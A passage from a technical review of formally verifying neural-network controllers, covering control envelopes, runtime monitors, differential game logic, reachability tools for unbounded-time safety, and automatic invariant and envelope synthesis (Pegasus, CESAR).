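The total bounded by the theorem also leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although the controller's first decision accounts for it. This gap looks easy to close, because the initial amount only decays and the same induction should work with it included. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate whether the network treats patients well, and a network that gives almost no drug would still satisfy the safety condition.

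Sirman and colleagues name VerSAILLE as the closest earlier work. The main difference is that VerSAILLE derives the condition on the network mechanically from an already proved contract, while they worked theirs out by hand and then proved that it suffices.

### Checking beforehand or at runtime

Both ways of checking need a proved envelope, which sometimes doesn't exist. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies drones that may stay in the air for any length of time. The paper reports that their motion was too complex for KeYmaera X, so it replaces the original goal with two weaker ones. One omits the drone's overall motion, and the other has a time limit.

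A network that has been verified against a proved envelope needs no fallback, because it always supplies a permitted action itself. Prebet and colleagues therefore recommend prior verification for systems without an obvious fallback. The checks on the plant are still necessary, because on the wet road of the previous section a verified network would brake as the envelope requires and still hit the obstacle.

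Verification before deployment also finds faults that testing misses. Prebet and colleagues trained their first highway network in a simulator where the car ahead rarely brakes hard. NCubeV found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. They trained a second network in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops, and it drove 1,000 times behind a braking car without crashing. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. Of these, 181 and 40 respectively happened even under full braking and were artefacts of the simulator's time steps. A simulated airship tested by Teuber and colleagues likewise flew 30,000 steps without a crash, although its network chose potentially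 unsafe actions in large parts of the input space.

A network that fails the check can still be usable with a monitor. The first highway network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives behind a braking car. With either a monitor or a shield, it didn't crash, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The computation a monitor needs also doesn't grow with the size of the network, so for networks far larger than a few hundred units, only monitoring, and not verification, has been shown to work with these envelopes.

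Any change to the weights invalidates the verifier's result, so a network that keeps learning while it operates needs a monitor. After retraining, only the network check has to be repeated, since the contract and the query stay the same. The unsafe regions can also guide the retraining. The larger cruise-control network of Teuber and colleagues chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They trained it twice more, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. N³V then proved it safe everywhere except at relative distances below 0.08 and low relative speeds.

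Success of this kind is still rare. Both highway networks failed, and Teuber and colleagues describe the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time as the main obstacle to further case studies. For the remaining part of the cruise-control problem, they suggest an emergency-braking controller. This combines the two approaches, and the fallback only has to monitor less than a thousandth of a percent of the input range.

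## Environments that act against the controller

The obstacle in the car example never moves. If it were a cyclist, the proof would need an assumption about how cyclists move. An engineer could treat the cyclist's movements as uncertainty and prove the car safe for all of them, or treat the cyclist as an opponent and ask whether the car can respond safely to every move. These are different questions, and dL is built for the first.

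### When every choice is hostile

The box formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α, regardless of who makes which choice. In the car program, the controller picks an acceleration and the environment picks how long it lasts. The box treats both choices as adversarial, so φ must hold for every combination of them. This is appropriate for verifying an envelope, because an untrusted network will choose actions inside it, but not for asking whether any controller could ensure φ.

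Platzer illustrates the difference with a car that has two gears. Suppose a car at 20 m/s can brake at either 5 or 2 m/s², picks one rate, and keeps it for any length of time. It stops within 40 metres at the higher rate and within 100 metres at the lower. The box formula requires 100 metres because it covers every run, including those with weak braking, but a driver who can choose the rate needs only 40.

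The diamond formula has the opposite problem. It resolves every choice in the controller's favour, including how much time passes, so it is true even one metre from the obstacle, because some run ends after zero seconds.

Nesting the box and diamond modalities helps a little. The formula [cyclist]⟨car⟩ safe means that for every move by the cyclist, the car has a response that leads to a safe state. But the formula covers only one exchange, and a trip has no fixed number of exchanges.

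### Angel and Demon

The programs of differential game logic (dGL) are *hybrid games*, which divide the choices between two players, Angel and Demon. By default, Angel makes every choice: which branch to take, how often to repeat a loop and how long to follow a differential equation. The only operator dGL adds to dL is the *dual*, written αᵈ, which swaps the players' roles in α. Platzer (2014) proves in *Differential Game Logic* that dGL can express properties that dL cannot.

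The modalities now refer to winning strategies:

> ⟨α⟩φ: Angel can make sure that φ is true at the end, whatever Demon does
>
> [α]φ: Demon can make sure that φ is true at the end, whatever Angel does

The rules of α are the same in both formulas. In a game without duals, Demon has no choices, so [α]φ again means that φ is true after every run, and all dL formulas keep their meaning.

For the car with two braking rates, the dual goes around the choice of rate:

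> [(a := −5 ∪ a := −2)ᵈ; plant] safe

Demon is now the driver and wins from 40 metres. If the dual also covered the plant, the formula would be true but worthless, because Demon could let no time pass and win from any state in which the car had not yet crashed.

A player who fails a test loses immediately. Angel has to pass ?F, and Demon has to pass (?F)ᵈ. Either player can represent the controller. Demon does in this example, but in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), Angel controls the system and Demon controls the environment.

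### Who moves first

One of Platzer's examples has two robots, WALL-E and EVE, on a straight line. WALL-E has position w and speed v, and EVE has position e and speed f. In metres and seconds, the game is

```
( (u := 1 ∩ u := −1);  (g := 1 ∪ g := −1);  t := 0;
  {w′ = v, v′ = u, e′ = f, f′ = g, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ 1}ᵈ )ˣ
```

Two robots, WALL-E and EVE, start at most 1 metre apart with equal speeds, and EVE wins if they are at most 1 metre apart at the end. WALL-E plays Demon, whose choice and repetition are written ∩ and ˣ. In each round, WALL-E picks an acceleration first, then EVE picks one. WALL-E also decides how long each round lasts, up to one second, and when the game ends.

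EVE has a simple winning strategy, which is to copy WALL-E's acceleration. The speeds then stay equal and the distance never changes.

Swapping the first two choices makes EVE commit first. If the robots start side by side and EVE accelerates, WALL-E brakes, and after one second EVE is 1 metre ahead and 2 m/s faster. EVE's best move in the next round is to brake, but WALL-E brakes too, so the difference in speed remains and EVE ends up 3 metres ahead. If EVE brakes in the first round, WALL-E wins by accelerating in both rounds. From any permitted start, WALL-E can get at least 2 metres away from EVE in two rounds.

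The order of moves in a model therefore represents what information each player has when choosing a move. A controller that acts on a sensor reading taken before the cyclist swerved is in EVE's position in the second game.

In reality, neither robot controls the timing. Platzer gives that control to WALL-E because EVE has no reason to expect the timing to help. An engineer working for WALL-E would give it to EVE for the same reason. From some states, neither robot may be able to guarantee a win when its opponent controls the timing, and the outcome then depends on the actual timing.

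The players need not be enemies. For example, two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may both climb. Platzer uses the term "analytic competition" for such cases, where the conflict comes from the worst-case analysis rather than the players' goals.

### Winning regions

In dL, the meaning of a program is the set of pairs of states that its runs connect. This is not enough for a game, because the outcome depends on how the players respond to each other. The meaning of a game is a function that maps each set X of goal states to its *winning region*, the set of states from which Angel can force the game into X.

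| Game | Angel's winning region for the goal X |
|---|---|
| x := e | states that the assignment takes into X |
| ?F | states in X where F is true |
| α ∪ β | states from which Angel wins α or wins β |
| α; β | Angel's region for α, with Angel's region for β as the goal |
| α* | the smallest set that contains X and every state from which one round of α can force a return to the set |
| αᵈ | states from which Angel could not force α outside X |

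The table suggests an algorithm for loops, which is to start with X and keep adding states from which one more round is enough. For games this may take more than infinitely many steps. Consider

> (x := x + 1; {x′ = 1}ᵈ  ∪  x := x − 1)*

where Angel wants to stop with x at least 0 and below 1. From 3.5, Angel subtracts 1 three times. From −0.5, Angel has to add 1, and Demon can then raise x to a million or any other number. Angel still wins by subtracting, but nobody can say in advance how many rounds it will take. The algorithm needs infinitely many steps to cover all positive numbers. Only then can it add the numbers from −1 to 0, and it needs infinitely many more steps for the remaining negative ones. Platzer proved that other games need far longer infinite sequences, so working backwards from the goal cannot be a general method. The proof rules of dGL avoid this calculation, and they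 are complete in the same relative sense as those of dL.

Every hybrid game is *determined*, meaning that from each state exactly one player has a winning strategy:

> [α]φ  ↔  ¬⟨α⟩¬φ

The semantics rules out stalemates by requiring Angel to stop repeating after finitely many rounds. In (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*, for example, Angel wants x to be 0, but Demon can pick 1 every round. Angel can't repeat forever, so Demon wins unless x was already 0. Because of determinacy, a proof that no controller strategy wins also shows that the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller. Redesigning the software then won't help unless the rules of the game change too.

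### Proof principles that fail

Most dL axioms, including those for choice and sequence, still hold with their new meanings, and so does the loop rule from the car proof. Platzer identifies exactly six principles that separate the two logics.

Kripke's axiom K is probably the most inconvenient dL axiom to lose when moving to games. In dL, K justifies concluding that if every run is safe and every run is punctual, then every run is both. In a game, the controller may have one strategy that guarantees safety and another that guarantees punctuality, but none that guarantees both. Engineers therefore can't prove two requirements separately and then combine the proofs.

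Under Gödel's rule, whatever is true in all states is true after every run, and under the vacuous axiom, a program can't affect facts about variables it doesn't change. Both fail for games because Angel may be able to force Demon into a test that Demon cannot pass. Demon then loses, even if the goal is always true, such as 0 = 0.

The other three are the induction axiom, Harel's convergence axiom and the Barcan axiom. The induction axiom resembles the loop rule, but it requires J → [α]J only along some strategy of Demon's, while the loop rule requires it in all states. In Platzer's counterexample, soccer robots can always make their batteries last one more cycle by powering down, but that doesn't mean they can keep them charged throughout a match. Convergence fails in a similar way, because a robot that can always get one step closer may never arrive. The Barcan axiom would allow us to infer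 from "this tournament will have a winner" that somebody can name the winner now.

### Opponents that never stop moving

In a hybrid game, the only choice during continuous motion is when it ends. That is adequate for a wind that changes now and then, but not for turbulence. In a *differential game*, both players act at every instant. Platzer (2015), in *Differential Hybrid Games*, combines the two kinds and uses an airship as the example. Its position x on a map follows

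> x′ = v + p·y + r·z

where v is the wind, p the propeller's top speed and r the greatest speed of the turbulence. The airship chooses y and the turbulence chooses z, each a vector of length at most 1. The airship has to choose without knowing the turbulence, which may respond to it.

If r is greater than p, the airship is helpless. If p is greater than the sum of the wind speed and r, it can fly anywhere. The interesting cases lie between these, and Platzer uses p = 3/4 and r = 1/2, with wind speeds greater than both.

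Suppose the wind speed is 1 and an obstacle lies directly downwind. The airship can't stop, but turbulence can cancel at most 0.5 of the propeller's 0.75, which leaves at least 0.25 in the direction the airship steers. This is enough to stay on one side of a line at 14.5 degrees to the wind, the angle whose sine is 0.25. The line clears an obstacle of radius 10 metres if the obstacle's centre is at least 10/0.25 = 40 metres away. If the centre is closer, turbulence that always opposes the propeller forces a collision.

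Being on the safe side of the line is a *differential game invariant*, a condition that one player can preserve whatever the other does. Such invariants prove safety for unlimited time without requiring a solution to the game's equations. The usual alternative is to solve partial differential equations numerically, but the theory behind this is delicate. Platzer found a mistake in the correctness proof of one earlier method, which its authors confirmed.

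The full game also has a loop in which the airship's opponent can change the wind and introduce a new obstacle, but only after passing a test ?C. The condition C rules out obstacles that appear too late to avoid.

### A network in the airship

Teuber and colleagues based their airship study on this game. They first rewrote it as an ordinary dL contract and proved that contract. They could do this because an envelope already specifies the controller's good replies. If every action the envelope permits is safe, the proof can treat the controller's choice among them as hostile. Kabra and colleagues compute such envelopes from games automatically.

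The network that flew 30,000 steps without a crash had trained for 1.4 million steps in turbulence of uniformly random direction and strength. N³V took 4.1 hours to map the large parts of the input space where the network might act unsafely, and it found concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. The exact check was limited to four seconds, so some of the other flagged areas may be false alarms.

Testing missed the problem because the unsafe behaviour appears only after particular sequences of turbulence. If a crash required ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of all directions, random turbulence would produce that sequence once in ten billion attempts, and 30,000 steps would almost certainly miss it. An opponent searching for the sequence would find it immediately.

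### How strong an opponent to assume

Turbulence doesn't look for anything, which is the basis of the main objection to this approach. A controller that prepares for a malicious wind will take detours that no real wind makes necessary. The calculation above shows how expensive this can be. For an obstacle of radius 10 metres directly downwind, the required distance depends on r as follows:

| Greatest turbulence r | Distance to the obstacle's centre |
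|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 m |
| 0.25 | 20 m |
| 0.5 | 40 m |
| 0.7 | 200 m |

At r = 0.75 no distance is enough.

The environment need not be all-powerful, which is the usual reply to the charge that games force engineers to assume the worst. The model can limit the strength of the turbulence, as r does, or add tests that the environment has to pass, as C does. In the notation of Kabra and colleagues, !Q makes the environment lose if it violates Q. The result then depends on the restriction. If the environment faces a test it cannot pass, the controller wins every game, and the proof is as vacuous as one about a dL controller with no runs.

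The restriction should therefore be chosen from data. For r, the limit on gust strength, this means a record of gusts along the routes the airship will fly. If 3,000 independent hours contain no gust above r, the rate of such gusts is below one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. A limit on strength alone still allows the worst gust to blow forever, so the record should also show how long strong gusts last. If they always die down within seconds, a limit on their duration would let the airship pass much closer. Teuber and colleagues used simulated turbulence, so their study can't show whether real wind ever follows the dangerous sequences.

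It also matters whether the disturbance responds to the controller. Wind doesn't, so a model in which it reacts to each control action may be too pessimistic. Drivers and cyclists do, and they may behave differently once they learn that a car always gives way. Data recorded before the car was on the road would then understate the range of behavior it will face, which is a reason to allow human opponents more freedom than those data suggest.

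## Guarantees for bounded and unbounded time

The proof for the airship covers flights of any length. A flowpipe for the same airship would cover only the time span that the tool computed, so it would not rule out a collision one second later. Teuber and colleagues observe that closed-loop tools for neural controllers usually cover seconds of operation rather than minutes or hours, while a cruise control has to be safe for a trip of any length.

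Running the tool over a longer time span soon stops helping. In a talk on their work, Hellwig and colleagues say that reachable sets generally diverge or become too loose as time grows. A reachability calculation can still prove safety for unlimited time if one of its sets maps into itself, so Sirman and colleagues overstate the limitation when they call unlimited guarantees inaccessible to closed-loop tools.

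### A set that maps into itself

Suppose a tool computes the states reachable from a set S over one control cycle and finds that every state at the end of the cycle lies in S. Every later cycle then also starts in S, so if the system stays safe throughout that one cycle, it is safe forever. This is the loop rule of dL with S as the invariant, except that the tool establishes the induction step by computing a reachable set.

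For example, with the two-unit network that always outputs −x, the linear bounds narrowed the range of x from between −1 and 1 to between −0.75 and 0.75 in one half-second cycle, and no state leaves the starting range during that cycle. This calculation therefore proves that x stays between −1 and 1 forever. The plain intervals grew in the same cycle, so they prove nothing about later cycles.

Control theorists call S a *forward-invariant set* when the controller is fixed. A set is *control invariant* if the controller can always choose an input that keeps the system in the set, and *robust* control invariant if this holds for every disturbance in a given range.

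### When the set fails to close

The car example shows how over-approximation can cause a check to reject a valid invariant. Under full braking, 2Bd − v² stays constant, so a car that starts on the edge of J (the states with room to stop) stays on the edge. Any enclosure that exceeds the true reachable set there, however slightly, includes states outside J, and the check fails. The dL proof avoids this problem because it shows that the derivative of 2Bd − v² is exactly zero.

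The usual remedy is a smaller set with some slack. For example, if the brakes achieve 5 m/s² and the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, one can use the set for brakes of 4.5 m/s², which is d ≥ v²/9. A car braking from the edge of this set at 20 m/s is 22 cm inside it after one cycle, so the tool may overestimate by that much. At 1 m/s the tolerance is only 8 mm. The smaller set also excludes distances between 40 and 44.4 metres at 20 m/s, from which the car could still stop.

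The shape of the set is also a problem, since tools compute with boxes and other flat-sided sets, while the edge of an invariant is often curved. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, address this for the case where a vendor gives a regulator a finished neural controller. They train an invertible network, which acts as a change of coordinates, until the closed loop appears to map a fixed box in the new coordinates into itself. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then tries to prove that it does. In the original coordinates, this box is a curved set.

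Song and colleagues found such sets for all 45 of their test systems. The method they compared against found none, but its failure is weak evidence because they had adapted it from a problem in which training may change the controller. The 45 successes are better evidence that such sets can be found for a given network. Each guarantee covers only runs that start inside the set, and a separate check is needed to show that the set contains no unsafe states. The one-step check also compares states one sampling period apart, so safety between samples must be shown separately.

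*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest control invariant set from inside and from outside, for plants whose model includes a neural network. The gap between the two approximations limits how much the inner one leaves out, and therefore how much a better method could add.

### Four reachability tools on cruise control

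Teuber and colleagues tested closed-loop tools from the field's 2022 annual competition on their cruise-control example, in which one car follows another driving at constant speed. The relative distance ranges from 0 to 100 and the relative speed from −200 to 200. The controller acts at least every 0.1 seconds and can choose accelerations from −100 to 100.

| Tool | Configurations tried | Share of states | Time | Best result |
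|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 100% | 124 s | safe for unlimited time |

NNV's 0.1 seconds is a single control cycle. The large accelerations help explain why the tools struggled, since 100 m/s² would be about ten times gravity. If a tool cannot narrow down the network's output, it has to allow for the whole range, which makes the speed uncertain by 20 and the distance by 1 after one cycle.

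The last row needs two corrections. The time of 124 seconds is for the retrained network, which still had a small unproved region, so the share is slightly less than 100%. According to Teuber and colleagues, the other tools were tested on the original, unsafe network.

They then tried to use NNV to get a guarantee for unbounded time by checking that no run leaves the invariant. NNV accepts only linear conditions, so they had to replace the invariant's curved edge with straight pieces. The check was bound to fail with a starting set larger than the invariant, so they used a smaller one that left out all speeds within 5 of the edge. With this smaller set, NNV "verified" the retrained network for distances from 2 to 3, but also the original network, which has known counterexamples. At those distances, the omitted strip makes up a fifth to a quarter of the approach speeds from which the car can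 still stop.

The tools have improved since this comparison was made. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to ten times for JuliaReach and NNV on one benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) list CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks in this year's competition. Yet even if NNV ran ten times faster, it would still need 71 seconds for one cycle on a tiny share of the states, and speed alone doesn't cause a reachable set to close.

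The larger unfairness is that N³V started with a proved envelope and its invariant, so it never had to analyse the car's motion, while the other tools did. The experiment is good evidence that an envelope helps enormously if one exists, but much weaker evidence about which approach is better without one.

### Short tasks and missing envelopes

Many tasks end soon enough for a bounded-time proof to cover them. A parking manoeuvre, for example, takes less than a minute. Even the antibiotic controller might qualify. Sirman and colleagues generated its training data by simulating 24 days of treatment with one dose every 12 hours, so a proof for a patient treated for that long would only need to cover 48 decisions. But they also used a theorem prover because they wanted one proof for patients who absorb and eliminate the drug at different rates, and that reason is harder to dismiss.

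Also, few systems have an envelope, and the gliding drones mentioned earlier had none. A reachability tool needs only the equations and the network, so an engineer can use one from the start.

A bounded calculation can give a guarantee for unbounded time if it ends in a safe set of states where the controller can keep the system. Hellwig and colleagues mention that such control invariant sets commonly serve as the required end point of each plan in model predictive control. For the car, standing still with the brakes on is such an end point. If a flowpipe follows the car through four seconds of braking from 20 m/s to a standstill without touching the obstacle, the guarantee covers all later times as well.

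### From zonotopes to a proof in dL

Hellwig and colleagues use a reachability tool to find an invariant set and KeYmaera X to check it. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. An optimiser searches for a robust control invariant set of the largest possible volume, in the form of a zonotope. It uses reachable sets of the kind that the tool CORA computes.
2. A conversion routine turns the floating-point numbers in the result into exact fractions.
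3. KeYmaera X proves a Taylor model for the plant's motion over one sampling period. The proof shows that the model's error band widens faster than the true motion can drift away from the polynomial.
4. A numerical solver looks for evidence that the resulting enclosure lies inside the required zonotope, and KeYmaera X checks that evidence.
5. A derived rule of dL concludes that the system is safe for unlimited time.

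Let Δt be the sampling period, X the safe region and E(x, u) the envelope, which is true if input u is permitted in state x. For S to be a robust control invariant set with this envelope, the state must be back in S after Δt and stay in X throughout the period, and the envelope may permit only inputs that the actuators can deliver. The state may leave S between samples, which allows larger sets than a definition that requires it to stay in S.

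That freedom complicates the induction. The modelled plant may stop at any moment, including one when the state is outside S, so membership in S cannot be the loop invariant. In the proofs accompanying their 2025 preprint, Hellwig and colleagues use a formula about the rest of the period instead:

> [plant] X  ∧  [plant](t = Δt → ∃u E(x, u))  ∧  0 ≤ t ≤ Δt

In words, the state stays safe until the next sampling instant, when the controller will have a permitted input. Invariants in dL may contain box formulas, so dL can express this condition without being extended.

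The derived rule therefore has two premises, one for safety during a period and one for a permitted input at its end. Safety during a period would be enough to prove the box formula, because a controller with no permitted input has no further runs in the model. But a real controller always sends something to the motor, so the guarantee is worth having only if a permitted input always exists. The same caution applies at the start. A state outside S has no permitted first input and hence no runs, so an engineer must check separately that the real starting states lie in S. (The published model tests only that the first input is permitted in *some* state. The slides of the talk have the correct test, and the proof relies on it.)

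### A witness for containment

Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another takes a lot of computation. For every choice of the inner zonotope's coefficients, there must be coefficients for the outer one that give the same point. The zonotopes here typically have ten to twenty generators, which is too many for quantifier elimination.

Write the inner zonotope as c + Gλ and the outer one as b + Hμ, where the columns of G and H are the generators and all entries of λ and μ lie between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

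> HΓ = G,  Hβ = b − c,  and in each row of (Γ, β) the absolute values add up to at most 1

If the search finds Γ and β, every inner point c + Gλ equals b + H(Γλ − β), and the row condition keeps the entries of Γλ − β between −1 and 1, so the point lies in the outer zonotope. The outer zonotope can contain the inner one even when no such Γ and β exist, so failing to find them doesn't show that the inner zonotope extends outside the outer one.

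Take a square with x and y from −0.9 to 0.9 and a diamond with its corners 2 units from the centre. The diamond's generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both centres are at 0, so β = 0. Then

> Γ = ( 0.45  0.45 ;  0.45  −0.45 )

is a witness, because HΓ has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and each row of Γ adds up to 0.9. Finding Γ takes a solver, but checking it takes one matrix multiplication and a few sums.

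Solvers work with rounded numbers, so HΓ = G will rarely hold exactly. Hellwig and colleagues prove a version that tolerates an error ε in this equation if the row sums are at most 1 − ε‖H⁺‖. Here H⁺ is a matrix with HH⁺ = I, and ‖H⁺‖ is its largest row sum of absolute values. If the solver returns 0.4499 for each 0.45 above, ε is 0.0002 and ‖H⁺‖ is 1. Each row adds up to 0.8998, which is below the limit of 0.9998, so the proof still succeeds. Even a faulty solver cannot make KeYmaera X accept a false containment, though it can make the proof fail.

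### Two small case studies

| | Point mass of 1 kg | Jet engine |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, speed | mass flow, pressure rise |
| Safe region | ±1 m, ±1 m/s | ±0.2, ±0.2 |
| Input | force, ±1 N | ±0.3 |
| Disturbance | ±0.1 m/s, ±0.1 m/s² | ±0.025 |
| Sampling period | 0.1 s | 0.1 time units |
| Taylor error after one period | 0.0000001 m in position | 0.029 in mass flow |

The jet engine is the harder case because its equations contain a squared term and a cubed term. Its error band is also much wider, at about 14% of the distance from the centre of the safe region to its edge.

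These examples demonstrate less than the theorems allow. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containments by looking at a plot, although their rule would yield a formal proof, and they give no computation times. The disturbances also seem to be missing from the dL part. In the point-mass example, a disturbance of 0.1 m/s can move the mass by a centimetre in one period, 100,000 times the printed error bound, and the polynomial doesn't include the disturbance either. The dL part of that example therefore covers only undisturbed motion. In their talk, Hellwig and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and name higher dimensions and the manual transfer from CORA to KeYmaera X as the remaining problems.

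### Same plant, same network, same claim

The two traditions complement each other in finding and proving an invariant set. The optimiser searches for the set, which people would otherwise have to do for a dL proof, and the dL rule extends a calculation about a tenth of a second to a theorem about all time. The result also suits neural controllers, although neither case study contains one. A zonotope has flat sides, so checking whether a network obeys such an envelope involves only linear conditions, and an ordinary network verifier could do it without Mosaic.

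The car proof still has an advantage over any computed set because it holds for every braking rate and sampling period at once. The zonotope for the point mass holds for 1 kg and 0.1 seconds, and a heavier mass needs a new calculation.

We don't yet know how much of the state space a set-based method can cover without an envelope. A good test would be the retrained cruise-control network, with braking rates that a car can achieve. Each tool would have to prove that the car never hits the one in front, for unlimited time and from as many starting states as possible. The comparison should include current reachability tools, the method of Song and colleagues, and N³V. It should measure the share of states with room to stop that each method certifies, and the total time each takes, including the days somebody spent on the envelope. If the set-based methods certified nearly all of these states,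 hand-made envelopes would be unnecessary for plants of this size. A second test, on a plant for which nobody has an envelope, such as the gliding drone, would show whether N³V keeps its advantage when somebody has to build the envelope first.

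## Where invariants and control envelopes come from

Somebody has to prove an envelope before a network can be checked against it. For the car, this meant finding the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd and the condition G for accelerating. Programs can now find both formulas, and can do the same for some much harder systems.

### Searching for invariants

Suppose a system follows a differential equation from some starting states and must avoid some unsafe ones. In principle, one could find an invariant that separates the two by brute force, writing a general polynomial inequality with unknown coefficients and using quantifier elimination to search for values that work. But each coefficient adds a variable, and the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

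Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, describe a program that combines several faster methods, each of which finds only certain kinds of invariant. The fastest include the search for *conserved quantities*, expressions whose value never changes during the motion. For the braking car, with d′ = −v and v′ = −B, the search starts from a general polynomial of degree 2:

> p = c₀ + c₁d + c₂v + c₃d² + c₄dv + c₅v²

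Its rate of change is

> p′ = −Bc₂ − (c₁ + 2Bc₅)v − Bc₄d − 2c₃dv − c₄v²

This is zero everywhere only if each coefficient is zero, so c₂, c₃ and c₄ are 0 and c₁ = −2Bc₅. Choosing c₅ = −1 and c₀ = 0 gives p = 2Bd − v². The smallest value of p among the starting states is 0, because the car starts with room to stop, so p ≥ 0 is an invariant. A person had to supply this formula in the dL proof, but here finding it took only linear equations.

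For the accelerating car, the same search finds that v − At and 2Ad + v² are conserved. The quantity M from the earlier proof is a combination of these two, but infinitely many other combinations are also conserved, and the search doesn't single out M.

A *Darboux polynomial* is a polynomial p with p′ = αp, where α is also a polynomial. It keeps its sign even as its value changes, so p > 0, p = 0 and p < 0 are all invariants. The speed v of the coasting car, which needed a differential ghost earlier, is an example because v′ = −v. Finding Darboux polynomials is harder than finding conserved quantities because p and α are both unknown and their product makes the equations nonlinear.

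A *barrier certificate* is a polynomial p that is at most 0 in all starting states and positive in all unsafe ones. In the simplest version, p′ ≤ 0 everywhere, so p never increases as the system evolves, and the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. A more general version requires only p′ ≤ λp for some constant λ.

### One car, two proofs

The coasting car starts at a distance d of at least 50 metres from the obstacle, at a speed v above 0 and at most 20 m/s, and moves according to d′ = −v and v′ = −v.

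The first proof uses the conserved quantity d − v, which starts at 30 or more. This alone doesn't guarantee that d is positive, since d = −1 and v = −31 also give 30. But v is a Darboux polynomial, so it stays positive, and d therefore always exceeds 30.

The second proof uses the barrier certificate

> p = v²/40 + v − d + 15

In the starting states, p is at most 10 + 20 − 50 + 15 = −5. Its rate of change is −v²/20, which is never positive, so p never rises above −5. Wherever d ≤ 0, p is at least 5, even for negative speeds, so the car cannot reach the obstacle. This proof doesn't need a separate fact about v, but it shows only that the car stays at least 5 metres away.

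### Dividing the state space into cells

Another method, *qualitative abstraction*, chooses a few polynomials and divides the state space into cells according to their signs. For each pair of neighbouring cells, it checks whether the motion can cross from one to the other. The cells that the system can reach from its starting states then form an invariant.

For x′ = x(2 − x), the natural polynomials are x and x − 2, because motion stops where either is zero. Their signs divide the line into two points and three intervals, and the system never moves from one of these regions to another. A system that starts between 0 and 2 therefore stays there.

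If an invariant can be written using the signs of the chosen polynomials, an exact abstraction contains it. The difficulty is choosing the polynomials. Pegasus takes candidates from the problem statement, the factors of the differential equations and the derivatives of those factors.

### Combining the methods

Pegasus first tries the methods that need less computation. It adds every invariant it finds to the evolution domain, as in a differential cut, so later methods can use it. In one benchmark with variables x₁ and x₂, it first finds the Darboux polynomial x₁, which restricts the search to x₁ > 0. Qualitative analysis then shows that x₂ > 0 is also invariant, which holds only because x₁ is positive. A degree-2 barrier certificate completes the proof. The resulting region has sharp corners, so a single polynomial barrier certificate could not have described it.

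Sogokon and colleagues tested Pegasus on 150 problems from the literature with up to 16 variables. Its combined strategy solved 16 problems that no single method solved. They report the strategy's total time for the 100 problems it solved fastest, so it solved at least two thirds of the set. This success rate is weak evidence of how Pegasus would perform on complete control systems, because the problems involved only continuous motion and Sogokon and colleagues chose the starting and unsafe states for some of them.

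### Why wrong guesses do no harm

Barrier certificates usually come from numerical solvers, whose answers contain rounding errors. Suppose a solver returned 0.999v in place of v in the certificate above. Then p′ would be 0.001v − v²/20, which is positive at speeds between 0 and 0.02 m/s. A car at the edge of the region p ≤ 0 could leave it at these speeds, so p ≤ 0 would no longer be an invariant. The two certificates would look identical on a plot. A plot can also mislead when a candidate looks correct near the starting states but fails farther out, as in an example from Sogokon and colleagues.

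KeYmaera X proves every candidate invariant from Pegasus using the axioms of dL before relying on it. A wrong candidate fails this check, so it only wastes time. Pegasus can use rounding, heuristics and outside software because none of them can make a false theorem provable. It also gives KeYmaera X hints about how it found each invariant, and some proofs fail without them. In the benchmarks, finding an invariant almost always took longer than checking it.

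### Filling in the tests of a controller

An envelope needs more than an invariant for one differential equation, because it also has to specify when each action is allowed. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, start from a sketch in which an engineer lists the actions, the plant and the safety condition but leaves the tests blank. Their first example is a train that must stop before a given point. In the notation used for the car, the sketch is

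```
□₁  →  [( ((?□₂; a := A) ∪ (?□₃; a := −B)); plant )*]  d > 0
```

One solution is to put "false" in the first blank, which makes the formula valid because no starting state qualifies. CESAR therefore looks for the largest set of starting states and then for the most permissive tests. In differential game logic, the ideal first blank is

> [((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*] d > 0

Demon plays the controller here and chooses an action in each round. The formula is true in exactly those states from which a perfect controller could keep the train safe forever. Because the formula contains a loop, a program cannot directly compute where it is true. CESAR replaces the game with one that is easier to solve but at least as hard for the controller to win. Any state from which the controller can win the replacement is also one from which it can win the original game.

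The first such game allows only a *one-shot fallback*, meaning that the controller picks one action and keeps it forever. Repeating a := −B has no further effect, so the loop can be replaced by one continuous braking manoeuvre. Solving the differential equation and eliminating the quantifiers gives d > v²/(2B), without anyone having to supply a formula for stopping distance. For each action, CESAR then determines the states in this set from which one control cycle leads back into the set. Accelerating is allowed when G holds with a strict inequality, and braking is always allowed.

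One action is not always enough. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor with a corner can move only left or down, at a constant speed V. It arrives from the right and must turn down at the corner, because a dead end lies straight ahead. A one-shot fallback covers only the section where the robot can go down forever. CESAR's next refinement lets the controller switch actions once, which adds the section to the right of the corner, provided that the robot travels less than the corridor's width between decisions.

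For a corridor 2 metres wide, let x be the robot's horizontal distance from the middle of the downward section, so the robot can turn down when x is between −1 and 1. If it travels up to 1.5 metres between decisions, CESAR allows it to go left only while x > 0.5, so it cannot miss the turn. If it travels up to 2.5 metres, a robot at x = 1.2 is in trouble. Going down hits the wall, and going left may take it past the turn before the next decision. (The paper's text reverses the inequality between corridor width and distance, but its formula is correct.)

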